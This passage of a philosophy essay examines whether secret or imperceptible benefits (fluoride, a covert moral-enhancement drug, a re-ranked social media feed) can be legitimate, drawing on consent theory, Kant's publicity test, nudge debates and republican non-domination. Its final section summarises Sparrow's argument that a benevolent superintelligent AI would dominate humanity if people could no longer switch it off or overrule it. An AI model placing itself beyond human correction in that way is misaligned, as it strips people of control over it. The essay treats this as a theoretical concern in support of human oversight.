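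Enoch restricts this defence to non-alienation. Treating people as they would have wished can respect their commitments, but it cannot give them sovereignty, meaning the last say, which he thinks matters a great deal in politics. A dictatorship that happened to govern in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because the governed would have no say. He concludes that accounts of political authority based on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

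The transfusion case is also a poor model for the feed. The patient's sovereignty is hardly at stake because she cannot answer, but a platform could message its users and ask them. Enoch mentions a closer example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Users might feel the same way about a calmer feed.

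Whether people would agree to the enhancer depends largely on how informed and rational we imagine them to be. If Crutchfield's forecast of refusals is right, many would not agree even after being told the facts. A defender could say that they would agree if they were fully rational, but Enoch suspects that this condition brings back the second difficulty. Asking what a rational person would accept may just be asking whether there are good reasons for the drug. If so, the defender has returned to the view that a real benefit is enough.

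An intervener could try to find out what people would say instead of guessing. A deliberative poll gathers a representative sample of the public, gives them information, has them discuss it in small groups, and surveys them before and after. Some newer systems use language models to predict how each person would rate a policy statement, based on what that person has already said. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out that even a deliberative poll reveals a hypothetical public will, not the actual one. They recommend using AI-assisted judgements as a guide, but oppose using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions already made.

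Such a poll would be much better evidence of what users want than the platform's own opinion. However, a platform that can explain the programme to a sample of its users can usually explain it to the rest and ask them too, instead of inferring their answer.

### Agreement through representatives

When an elected council votes to fluoridate the water, it makes an actual decision, and residents had some part in choosing the council. This does not mean that each resident consented, since some voted for losing candidates and others may have chosen a winning candidate over an unrelated issue such as parking. Representation gives residents an equal say in choosing who makes the decision, instead of requiring each person's permission.

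For the water supply this seems a fair exchange, since people who share a water main have to control it collectively. But a platform can re-rank one user's feed without changing another's, so there is less reason for a collective decision to override an individual one. Users also did not elect the platform's managers.

A legislature could pass a law authorising platforms to demote hostile political posts. This would give the practice some democratic authority, but it would also let politicians influence how widely criticism of them spreads. Supporters of the law would need to show that its definition of hostility did not favour the party in power.

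Legislators could pass a public law allowing officials to run secret health programmes, much as they allow intelligence agencies to run secret operations. Voters would know about the law, but they could not ask candidates about continuing a particular drug they had never heard of. The enhancer raises a further problem because representatives would be using it to shape the motives of voters, who are supposed to shape what their representatives do.

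### Approval afterwards

Some writers on paternalism look for agreement after the fact. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will come to see the restrictions as wise. A ministry might make the same bet with a secret programme that it plans to reveal once people have felt the benefit.

Relying on approval given afterwards is a problem because the treatment can produce that approval. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people would have approved of an enhancer beforehand and 60 would not. The drug makes people more cooperative, and half of those 60 come to approve of it. The ministry then announces the programme and finds in a survey that 70% are in favour. Most people would have said no beforehand, and the ministry has a majority only because the drug raised approval by 30 percentage points.

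More generally, if a share *p* would have approved beforehand and the treatment converts a share *c* of the others, approval afterwards is *p* + *c*(1 − *p*), assuming nobody turns against it. Very different starting points can therefore lead to the same survey result:

| Would have approved beforehand | Share of the others converted | Approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 70% |
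| 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 25% | 70% |
| 70% | 0% | 70% |

Anyone who sees only the final survey cannot tell which row is true. A drug that made everybody grateful for it would win unanimous approval even if nobody had wanted it.

People often dislike the idea of something, try it and find that they were wrong, so not every change of mind is suspect. If residents approve of fluoride after ten years of fewer fillings, they have probably learned something, since the fluoride itself does not change their opinion of it. The enhancer, by contrast, acts on the attitudes that people would use to judge it. The feed is somewhere in between, because someone who feels warmer towards the other party may value the re-ranking partly because of that warmth.

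Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, calls consent both extremely important and often suspicious, and discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to their circumstances. Approval after secret enhancement with a drug is even more suspicious, because the people who want the approval also caused the change in attitudes. Crutchfield's account of authenticity would count the new attitudes as the person's own, but a survey still would not show what people would have chosen without the drug.

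Researchers could measure how much the treatment itself changes people's approval by leaving a random group untreated, describing the programme to them and asking whether they approve. If 40% of this group approve and 70% of the treated group do, the treatment accounts for the difference. This comparison is impossible when a programme reaches everyone. Even a well-conducted survey comes too late for anyone to refuse, and if people forgive the treatment afterwards, that doesn't mean they had a say in it.

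### How research ethics handles missing consent

Scientists face a version of this problem whenever full information would ruin a study. In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. An institutional review board, a committee that examines the ethics of proposed studies, may waive or alter the usual consent requirements only if:

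- the study involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of daily life or a routine examination;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- they could not practicably do it without identifiable information or samples, if they plan to use any;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

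Researchers often meet the last condition with a debriefing, in which they explain what they did and why. This informs the participants and gives them a chance to complain, although it does not undo what was done.

The secret enhancer would fail these conditions on risk alone. Re-ranking a feed might count as minimal risk, but the platform would also have to show that asking its users was impracticable, and predicting that some would refuse would not be enough. If it were, boards could waive consent in exactly the cases where people most want to withhold it. The rule also applies to studies, which an independent board reviews one at a time, and not to permanent policies.

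Authorised deception leaves participants with more control. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed that researchers who need to mislead participants should tell them in advance that the description of the study is incomplete or inaccurate in some respects, so that anyone who minds can decline. The revised Common Rule uses this idea in its exemption for certain harmless behavioural studies, which may deceive adults only if they have agreed beforehand to be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purposes.

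One could reasonably question whether anyone can consent to something unspecified. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor denies that ignorance or false beliefs make a person's decision less autonomous. If Taylor is right, participants can make a fully autonomous decision to join a study without knowing the details, and the reason for informing them must be something other than autonomy, such as protecting them from harm. But this argument does not cover people who are given a drug in secret, because they have made no decision to take it.

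### A feed experiment with general consent

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on X in which people agreed to a change without knowing what it would be. The paper appeared in *Science* in November 2025, but the details below come from the preprint, released a year earlier.

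The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and saw at least some political content. Participants installed the browser extension and received $20 for finishing the study. The extension only gathered baseline measurements for the first three days. It then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days and left the control groups' feeds unchanged.

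Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments. In one, which 727 people completed, the system pushed hostile political posts down the feed, which cut treated participants' exposure to them by 91.2% compared with the control group. In the other, which 529 people completed, it inserted more such posts. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Reducing hostile posts made these ratings 2.11 points warmer on average, and increasing them made the ratings 2.48 points colder. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.15 to 4.06 points and from 0.17 to 4.79, so the true effects could be very small or about twice as large as the averages.

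Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist commenting on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, considered a two-point shift meaningful because natural change would take roughly three years to produce it. That comparison doesn't show how long the effect lasts, and the researchers took their final measurements the day after the experiment ended.

Participants gave informed consent before installing the extension and could withdraw at any time without penalty. The researchers told them only the essentials about the study's purpose, so that they would not adjust their answers to please the researchers. According to The Decoder, participants knew that their feeds would change but not whether they would see more or fewer toxic posts. Their consent therefore had to cover a harmful version of the treatment as well as a helpful one. While scrolling, people in the group that saw more hostile posts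 reported more anger and sadness than their controls.

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the re-ranking. Treated participants and control groups gave similar answers to the final question about the extension's effects. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, 73.4% of treated participants reported no impact, compared with 76.4% of controls. When the researchers trained a statistical model to predict from people's answers whether they had received the treatment, it did about as well as chance.

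The extension delayed the first loading of the feed by about three seconds in every group, and 2.8% of participants mentioned a slowdown. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide based on the same experiment, gives the figure as 24 people, or 1.9%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking".

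The experiment shows that people can give real, though general, permission for a change they will not perceive. The change still worked when people were told that something would happen.

### If a platform did this to everyone

A platform could use much the same software on all its users, but the study participants' consent would not cover them. The participants volunteered, received payment and knew that the study would end. An ethics board had approved the procedures, and participants could leave the study by removing the extension and still use X. Users of a platform that secretly re-ranked every feed would have none of these protections.

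The researchers' own ethical defence is less helpful here. They note that platforms already intervene in people's feeds and argue that their study added no extra risk. Users did not choose the existing ranking either, so leaving the feed alone does not restore an arrangement they had agreed to. This is a reason to ask for better authority for both rankings, but it does not provide authority for the new one.

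Demoting posts across the whole platform would also involve their authors, whose agreement the experiment did not need. An author lost very little of their audience when the extension demoted a post for a few hundred participants, but could lose most of it if the platform demoted the post for everyone. Readers cannot consent to this on the author's behalf. The burden might also be uneven, since the language model classified 34.25% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile and 28.54% of those in Democrats' feeds.

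The benefit might not be the same either. Piccardi and colleagues' guide says that the browser method cannot show what happens when the feeds of whole groups change together. Politicians and activists might write less hostile posts once hostile ones stopped reaching people, or they might learn to express hostility in ways that the model missed. Users asked to approve the programme would need to know that this was uncertain.

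### The veto, and agreement in advance

The usual objection to requiring consent is that it would make public goods almost impossible to provide. Suppose that 1,000 households share a water main and each has a 99% chance of agreeing to fluoride, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If one household's refusal keeps fluoride out of the water, the households that wanted it have to go without it, and they didn't consent to that either.

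In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people who know how much time and effort it takes to reach unanimity on every policy could all agree to a rule that lets a smaller number decide. Each person consents to the rule and accepts that some of the results will be unwelcome. But hardly any community has agreed unanimously to its rules, so a real vote to authorise a class of interventions will leave some people on the losing side who have not consented. Defenders of prior authorisation have to argue that it still treats those people acceptably, and whether it does depends on its terms.

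Permission needs limits, because permission to do anything beneficial would let the intervener decide what counts as a benefit. For example, users might authorise a platform to test ways of reducing political hostility by moving posts, but not deleting or rewriting them, for up to ten days at a time. They would know the purpose and the worst that could happen, but not which days the test would run. The platform could tell them afterwards what it had done, as researchers do in a debriefing.

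Permission also needs an end date, because the population changes as well as the evidence. If 5% of a town's residents move away or die each year and newcomers replace them, only about 36% of those who voted for a programme will still live there after 20 years, and the newcomers will live under a programme they did not vote for. Fluoridation votes let residents reconsider, but permission without an end date can continue simply because nobody raises the matter.

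An opt-out matters most to those who voted no. For fluoride, a council could pay for filters or provide an untreated public tap. A household that used them would not harm its neighbours' teeth, because fluoride's benefit is largely private. X already lets users switch to a chronological feed, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of switching in each direction. That is only a rough opt-out from a re-ranking programme, because someone who objects to the demotion of political posts also has to give up every other recommendation. A separate switch for the demotion would be fairer, though the most hostile users might be the first to use it.

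Such a switch would defeat the plan for the enhancer, because it would release the people Crutchfield fears, those who would refuse the drug. Even if a population publicly authorised the drug for five years and gave up the right to leave, the end date might not protect them. The drug could have converted many of its opponents by the time they voted on renewal, as in the survey with 70% approval. A platform could avoid this by returning feeds to normal for a few weeks before asking users whether to continue, but a drug whose effects did not wear off would not allow such a pause.

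## The view that the policy must be open to public knowledge

Residents who vote against fluoride and lose still know that it is in their water, why the council put it there and which councillors supported it. Some philosophers think this knowledge matters more than agreement, so an intervention that people cannot perceive can be legitimate without each person's consent, as long as the policy behind it is public. They disagree about how public it has to be. Some require only that officials could defend the policy if it became known, while others require that people be able to recognise each instance that affects them.

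### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known version of this view in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. A maxim fails this test if revealing it would defeat its purpose, or if admitting to it would provoke everyone's opposition, which Kant thought could only happen because the maxim threatens everyone with injustice. In one of his examples, a large state announces that it will absorb any small state in the middle of its territory. Small states would then unite against it or rival powers would step in, and the plan would fail.

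Fluoridation passes Kant's test. The council can announce its policy, and the fluoride will protect residents' teeth whether or not they have read the announcement. Some residents will object, but not all will. The test applies to the principle behind the policy, so it doesn't matter that nobody can taste the fluoride.

The secret moral enhancer fails this requirement. Crutchfield wants to hide it because people who knew about it would refuse it, so officials could not announce their principle and still carry out the plan. The re-ranked feed is harder to judge. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment knew that their feeds would change, and the re-ranking still affected them, so a platform could probably announce such a programme without losing the benefit. But if the platform stays silent because it expects users to object, its principle includes avoiding their objections, and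 announcing that principle would prompt them to object.

Passing the publicity test does not make a policy just. Kant noted that someone with decisively superior power has no need to conceal his plans. A platform that users depended on too much to leave could announce that it would bury any post its owner disliked, and still do so.

### What the test asks

The legal philosopher David Luban examines the idea in *The Publicity Principle* (1996). He traces it to the Enlightenment belief that ordinary citizens can think about politics without a wiser guide. Plato held the opposite view and argued that governments need noble lies, myths that keep people loyal. The secret enhancer also depends on a deception for the public good, so its defenders must explain why citizens cannot be trusted with this decision when a democracy trusts them with so many others.

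The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Publicity* (2005) raises several difficulties with Kant's test, including that a plan can depend on secrecy without being unjust. For example, a police operation against the mafia will fail if the police announce its date, because the gangsters will hide. Luban suggests that such a failure is a sign of injustice only if its cause rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Gangsters have no justifiable claim to escape arrest, but people who would refuse a drug because they want to decide for themselves what kind of person to be do have a justifiable claim to refuse it, even if some of the others who refuse would be dangerous.

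Another difficulty is how specifically to describe the maxim. The police can publicize the rule that they "may raid suspected gangs without warning", but not the plan "We will raid this house on Tuesday". If officials may choose their own wording, almost any policy passes. Even Sidgwick's doctrine of secret morality might pass if it is stated as the principle that any means are acceptable if they serve the utilitarian ideal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, a ministry running the enhancer could say that its principle was to protect humanity from extinction. Kant does not say which level of description is correct. One possible solution is to require enough detail for people to know what might happen to them. The rule about police raids meets this standard, but the principle of protecting humanity does not, because people could not infer from it that they might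 be given a drug.

Kant also does not make clear which public he has in mind. He seems to mean an ideal, rational one, although his examples involve real states and rulers. If a town votes against fluoridation because of a false rumour, the vote does not show that fluoridation is unjust. But officials who only imagine a rational public can easily imagine one that agrees with them. Luban thought the best way to get policies that could survive publicity was to make it more likely that they would be made public.

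John Rawls asked for more than Kant did. In *A Theory of Justice*, people who live under public rules know the rules, know that everyone else knows them, and know that the others know this about them. This excludes any principle that works only if some people are unaware of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's work also requires that people be able to find out what the rules demand of them and to check, at least in aggregate, whether others are complying. For example, a town's residents can tell whether people in general have stopped littering without watching each person.

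Rawls meant these conditions, too, for basic institutions, not single policies. But the requirement that people be able to check is particularly useful for benefits nobody can perceive. Residents cannot taste whether the supplier is adding the promised amount of fluoride, but a laboratory can measure it in a sample from any tap. On a platform, every user's feed is different, so no single sample would reveal what the platform was doing to all users. If it announced that it was demoting hostile political posts, users would have to take its word unless it also gave outsiders the data to verify it.

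### How the demand grew in the debate about nudges

Much of the recent argument about openness concerns nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that predictably alter behaviour without banning options or changing incentives much. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level and cake on a lower shelf. Fluoride acts on teeth rather than choices, so it is not a nudge. The re-ranked feed is much closer to one, since it moves posts without deleting them.

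The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in *Nudge* (2008). They adopted what they called Rawls's publicity principle, which bars a government from choosing a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. This is weaker than Rawls's own requirement, because the government need not tell anyone about the policy. Officials could sincerely believe that they had a good defence and never find out whether the public would accept it. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, call the principle an insufficient safeguard against illegitimate manipulation by the state. They ask instead whether people can see what a nudge is meant to achieve and how it works, as they easily can with painted footprints leading to a recycling bin.

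Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that governments should actually inform people of efforts to shape their choices, even if this makes the efforts less effective. This would stop officials from relying on a defence they had never made public. It would not necessarily help anyone notice a particular nudge, because a general announcement that the government uses nudges might meet the requirement.

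Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that a general announcement is not enough. His example, according to *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen 2019), is subliminal messaging, which does not become acceptable just because a government admits to using it. But a notice beside every nudge would be excessive. Ivanković and Engelen point out that choices are always arranged in some way, and that governments do not remind people of every law each time it applies. As a compromise, Bovens proposed that a watchful person should be able to identify the intention behind each nudge and raise the alarm if the government exceeds its mandate. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt adds that this should not require unreasonable effort or understanding.

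In *Why Nudge?*, Sunstein asked for more than he and Thaler had at first. He wrote that nudges should be visible and monitored, and that the public should be able to scrutinise them in advance where feasible. He suggested the procedure American agencies use for many regulations, in which they publish a draft and invite comments before adopting it. This lets people object before they are nudged.

Bovens's standard is easier to meet for water than for feeds. Every glass from a fluoridated main contains fluoride, so a resident who knows about the policy also knows about each instance of it. A user who has read a platform's announcement still cannot tell which posts the platform has moved. Watching closely would probably not help much, since participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment knew that something would change and still could not tell what. To meet the standard, a platform would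 have to do more than announce the policy, for example by labeling each demoted post or providing a list that users could consult.

Ivanković and Engelen would not insist on transparency when the stakes are extremely high, as with nudges that save lives on the roads or make people less likely to act in racist ways. This exception is uncomfortably close to the case for the enhancer, whose supporters also expect it to save lives and reduce prejudice. Ivanković and Engelen acknowledge the danger of a slippery slope. The danger is especially serious for a secret intervention, because the officials who want to use the exception would also decide whether it applied, and nobody else would know that they had used it.

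### Three kinds of fact and four kinds of transparency

These demands are hard to compare because people use "transparent" to mean several things. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish three kinds of fact that someone might disclose. Applied to the feed, they are:

- the environmental fact that hostile political posts appear far down the page;
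- the effect fact that this tends to make users feel warmer towards their opponents;
- the nudger fact that the platform arranged the posts in this way in order to have that effect.

A platform that says it ranks posts "for quality" discloses a vague version of the environmental fact and neither of the other two. Users who discovered that some posts were ranked lower might still think this was an accident or a way to sell advertisements.

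De Marco and Douglas also separate four ways in which an intervention can be transparent. Two concern what the intervener discloses, and two concern what the people affected know or could find out. The test cases satisfy them to different degrees:

| Kind of transparency | What it requires | Fluoride with a published decision | Feed re-ranked without notice | Secret enhancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
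| Hypothetical disclosure | The intervener could defend the policy publicly, or would be willing to | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Actual disclosure | The intervener has told people | Yes | No | No |
| Hypothetical awareness | People could easily find out | Yes | No | No |
| Actual awareness | People know | Some do | No | No |

Thaler and Sunstein's original principle requires hypothetical disclosure, while Hausman and Welch, and later Sunstein, require actual disclosure. Bovens requires hypothetical awareness. Requiring actual awareness would be unreasonable for most public policies. Fluoridation, for example, could be illegitimate because a single resident never read the council's notices.

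The feed is the only case that hypothetical disclosure does not settle. The platform might have a good defence of its programme, so anyone who accepts Thaler and Sunstein's original principle could allow the platform to say nothing about it.

### Whether people must know about a nudge to resist it

One common argument for transparency is that people need it to protect themselves. De Marco and Douglas reconstruct it as follows:

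1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

They think the third premise is plausible if "transparent" means that people can easily find out about a nudge, but they deny the second. Suppose Giovanni, a chief executive, wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks and has the cafeteria put them at eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for something healthier and buys that. He easily resists the nudge, although he doesn't know about it and might have no easy way of finding out.

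Someone could object that Jacob felt no temptation and so had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, who is on a diet. The placement of the food tempts her, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and leaves it behind. In another version, she imagines that the chocolate pudding is mud, and the temptation fades. Unlike Jacob, she has to make an effort, but she can resist without knowing what Giovanni has done.

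A more serious objection is that Jacob and Liliana resist the food and not the nudge, because resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistance in this sense would not matter much morally. A cafeteria might put salad at eye level, and a diner who doesn't know why might easily ignore it and buy the chips she wanted. If a nudge were permissible only when people could deliberately defy it, the cafeteria would have wronged her, which is hard to believe.

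Transparency might even make some nudges harder to resist. If an employer enrols its workers in a pension and explains that it wants them to save more, the workers may take this as expert advice and stay in. De Marco and Douglas also note that studies have often found nudges work equally well after disclosure, though they consider this evidence limited.

Their argument succeeds against the second premise, but its examples have features that many imperceptible interventions lack. Jacob can see both kinds of snack and choose between them, whereas a user cannot choose to read a post without knowing it exists, and may never scroll far enough to find it. Liliana resists by thinking about a goal Giovanni's nudge has left intact, but the enhancer would act on her goals and motives, so it might change what she needed to resist it. People who buy bottled water for its taste avoid fluoride without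 knowing about it, but only by luck.

De Marco and Douglas set aside other reasons for openness, without claiming that it is unimportant, and they discuss single nudges aimed at single people, not policies for whole populations. One of those other reasons is that citizens cannot take part in deciding on a policy they have never heard of. This applies even to Jacob. Without knowing about the snacks, he can look after his own diet, but he cannot ask Giovanni to stop or warn colleagues who find the snacks harder to resist.

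### Secrets that the public has agreed to

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that secrecy about a policy's details can be legitimate if the decision to keep them secret is itself public. This replies to the objection that requiring publicity would forbid useful secrets, such as the timing of food inspections. If inspectors announced every visit, they would see kitchens that the staff had cleaned that morning. Citizens can know that inspectors arrive without warning, argue about whether they should, and vote for a party that would stop the practice, without knowing when the next visit will be.

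*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) develops Thompson's claim that some of the best reasons for secrecy are also reasons for openness. A legislature that passes a freedom of information law decides both which documents people may see and which ones officials may withhold. So the right to know and its limits come from the same democratic process. Officials sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason why a rule allowing this should fail Kant's test, provided that the public can discuss the grounds for refusing and there are procedural checks.

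Necessity alone does not provide this kind of authority. The Blog of the APA (2026) gives the example of Poland, whose government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had secret detention sites in the country. Polish leaders regarded the alliance with the United States as protection against Russia, and considered their help with the secret programme necessary for national security. Even if they were right about the danger, Polish voters could not decide whether to accept such help or such secrecy. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* points out that elections cannot control officials when voters lack the information to judge them.

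Thompson's condition would permit some secrecy about a feed. A platform could announce that it demotes hostile political posts, publish its definition of hostility, and say that it withholds some technical details so that people cannot write posts that evade detection. Users would then know what the platform was withholding and could object to it.

A public law allowing officials to put undisclosed drugs in the water to improve people's morals might formally satisfy the condition too. But people who read the law could frustrate the programme by switching to bottled water or paying for laboratory tests, and secrecy was meant to prevent such refusals. The legislature could avoid this by passing a vaguer law, perhaps one authorising "confidential measures for public safety", but voters would then not know that they were authorising a drug, so the law would not count as a public decision about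 the programme.

The two cases also differ in what people learn afterwards. A restaurant owner knows when the inspector has arrived, sees the report and can appeal against it. The enhancer would have to stay secret for as long as anyone might refuse it, possibly for ever, so the public might never be able to compare what officials did with what the law allowed.

### When the system is public but its reasons are not

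Publicity usually means that somebody knows the reasons for a decision and can share them, but with some AI systems there may be no such person. Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari examine public authorities that use machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in data instead of following rules a person wrote. They argue that better accuracy and efficiency are not enough to make the resulting decisions democratically legitimate. The authority must also give reasons that connect the decision with the law and the facts of the case, and make those reasons accessible to the person affected and to others with a relevant interest.

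This view is based on Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy, which holds that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals. People disagree about what justice demands, make mistakes and favour their own interests, so they cannot simply trust officials to have treated them fairly. Courts and agencies must also serve the aims an elected legislature sets, and citizens can only tell whether they do by knowing the reasons for their decisions.

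Machine learning can fall short on both requirements. A model may recommend refusing someone's application because the case resembles others that went badly, which is a fact about a group and not a reason drawn from that person's circumstances. It may also be so complicated that nobody can explain how it reached its result. Beckman and his colleagues do not rule out such systems, because the risk depends on how officials use them, whether the systems replace decisions that people used to make for accessible reasons, and whether the surrounding institutions still ensure that someone gives reasons.

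Their argument concerns public authorities, so it does not apply directly to a private platform. But suppose a legislature openly ordered every platform to use a public re-ranking system. Its developers trained it on surveys to predict which posts will make readers more hostile, without giving it a definition of hostility. Everyone knows the system exists, what it is for and how well it works on average, but nobody can say why it demoted any particular post.

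This system would pass Kant's test, and officials could satisfy Hausman and Welch by telling people about it. Readers might also be given an adequate reason for its effect on them. Doctors prescribed lithium for mood disorders long before anyone could explain how it worked, and they could justify doing so by pointing to trials. Officials could likewise tell readers that the system had reduced hostility in experiments.

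An author whose post has disappeared from view needs a different kind of reason. Knowing that the system works on average doesn't help her find out whether it understood her post, or whether it treats her party's posts more harshly than the other party's. Piccardi and colleagues' system would help her somewhat more, because it demotes posts that show at least four of eight listed signs. She can read a sentence that the language model labeled "social distrust" and argue that the label is wrong, even though nobody may be able to explain exactly why the model applied it.

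The legislature could try to solve the problem by having an official review each complaint and write an explanation. If the official judges the post independently and can restore it, the author gets a real reason from someone with the power to act on it. But if the official only invents a plausible justification for what the system did, the explanation will have played no part in the decision.

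## The view that the wrong lies in power no one can check

Republican political philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the American party) think a ministry or a platform wrongs people by holding power over them that they cannot control, even if it uses the power well and is open about it. A platform can be completely open about what it does to its users' feeds and still leave them no way to stop it. Republicans think this powerlessness is what people should object to in many hidden benefits.

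### The kindly master

The idea goes back to ancient Rome. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that the Romans used the word *dominatio* for a master's relationship to a slave, and regarded the slave as unfree however much the master let him do. A kindly master might never give an order and let his slave work, travel and speak as he likes. Republicans still consider this slave unfree, because he can do these things only while his master is willing, whereas anyone who defines freedom as the absence of interference has to call him free, since nobody interferes with him. Pettit's modern example is an employee whose boss could fire her for her political opinions but lets her say what she thinks. She speaks with his permission, which he can withdraw.

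In Pettit's account, an agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates someone if it has the power to interfere, more or less at will, in their basic liberties. Basic liberties are the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as speaking, associating with others and managing one's own affairs.

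The re-ranked feed interferes in at least one of these ways. It puts posts where users are unlikely to find them, and it may mislead users about how hostile political argument has become. The secret enhancer misleads parents, who believe they are agreeing only to a vaccine when they bring a child for vaccination. Fluoride takes away the option of cheap untreated water. Few people would call that option a basic liberty, so the complaint would be small if the council could add only fluoride. But republicans judge power by everything its holder could do with it. If a supplier can add fluoride whenever it likes, residents have reason to ask what would stop it from adding something else.

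For the same reason, a platform that ends its re-ranking programme still dominates its users, because it could restart the programme at any time with a different aim.

People can be in this position without knowing it. Pettit says that someone who later learns that another agent had such power over them will recognise that they were not fully free at the time. His rough test for how much protection people need, the "eyeball test", is whether they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Citizens who had never heard of the enhancer would not fear the officials who ran it, but they would still have good reason to, so they would fail the test.

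### Control that citizens share

A state strong enough to protect people from employers and platforms can also dominate those people. Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that citizens must therefore share equally in controlling the state. Their control must not depend on officials' willingness to go along with it, and it must be effective enough that people who dislike a decision can attribute it to "tough luck" rather than a hostile will.

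A resident who voted against fluoride can see her defeat as tough luck if the next vote might just as easily go against her neighbours, but not if the council always tries out new additives in her district first. In a similar example, Pettit says that a local council would dominate residents if it had the power to discriminate against one part of the area or one group.

Elections are only part of this control. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit also required that people be able to contest particular decisions effectively, which is hard when they cannot see who is benefiting them. An employee who loses her job can appeal or go to her union because she knows what happened and who did it, but a user who cannot tell that her feed has changed sees no reason to complain. People also have less reason to investigate a change that helps them than one that harms them. Without complaints, no court hears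 a case, and the platform may mistake its users' silence for satisfaction.

The republican view doesn't, however, require every citizen to know about every intervention, as long as somebody is able to enforce the rules. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect a person just by being present. A resident who has never heard of the rules on drinking water can still be safer because of them.

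### A stranger repairs the wiring

Suppose a stranger picks the lock of a house at night while the owner is away. He finds dangerous wiring behind the kitchen wall, repairs it perfectly, and leaves no trace. He looks at nothing private and takes nothing. The owner never finds out, and the house is safer.

Many people would feel that the stranger has done something wrong, although it is hard to name anything the owner has lost. Arthur Ripstein discusses a similar case in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), in which an intruder brings his own clean sheets, naps in someone's bed and does no damage. Ripstein uses the case against John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others can justify restricting a person's freedom, arguing that the law rightly forbids the nap even though it harms no one.

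Ripstein's explanation, which draws on Kant, is that people are entitled to decide how others may use their bodies and property. The sleeper uses the bed for a purpose its owner has not approved. Similarly, the stranger who opened up the kitchen wall made a decision that the owner of the house was entitled to make, however well the stranger did the work.

A republican would object to the stranger's power to enter the house whenever he likes and do whatever he likes there, which makes the owner's safety depend on the stranger's good intentions. The law against burglary would normally restrain him, but it relies on people noticing a break-in and reporting it. Because he leaves no trace, the law could not restrain him even if he came to steal.

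The two explanations give different answers if we change the story. Suppose the stranger has the same skills but never enters anybody's house. Ripstein would have no complaint, because the stranger has used nothing that belongs to someone else. Republicans would still worry that he could enter any house undetected. Now suppose he does enter, but a hidden camera records him and the owner can have him arrested. The republican complaint is weaker because the owner has regained some control, but Ripstein's is unchanged because the stranger still used the house without permission.

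Ripstein's account better explains what is wrong with the visit, and it applies directly to the secret enhancer, which acts on people's bodies without their permission. It is less helpful where the thing affected does not belong to one person. No single household is entitled to decide what goes into a shared water main. A platform can claim that it owns the feed and is only rearranging its own pages. On the republican account, however, a company's power over what millions of people read can threaten their freedom no matter who owns the servers.

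### Friendly machines

Robert Sparrow, who also wrote the egalitarian criticism of moral enhancement, applied Pettit's theory to artificial intelligence in 2023. He was responding to the hope that a superintelligent AI would be safe if its designers made it friendly. According to Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Sparrow argues that such a system would still dominate humanity, as a benevolent dictator does, because it could interfere in people's choices at will. In his view, it would not be enough for the AI to consult people, because citizens are free under a government only if they can ultimately overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

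His argument therefore depends on people no longer being able to switch the system off or overrule it. If they could, and could tell when they needed to, the AI would be much less like a master. The software that re-ranks a feed is a different case because the company that runs it can turn it off, so the concern for users is the company's power over them.

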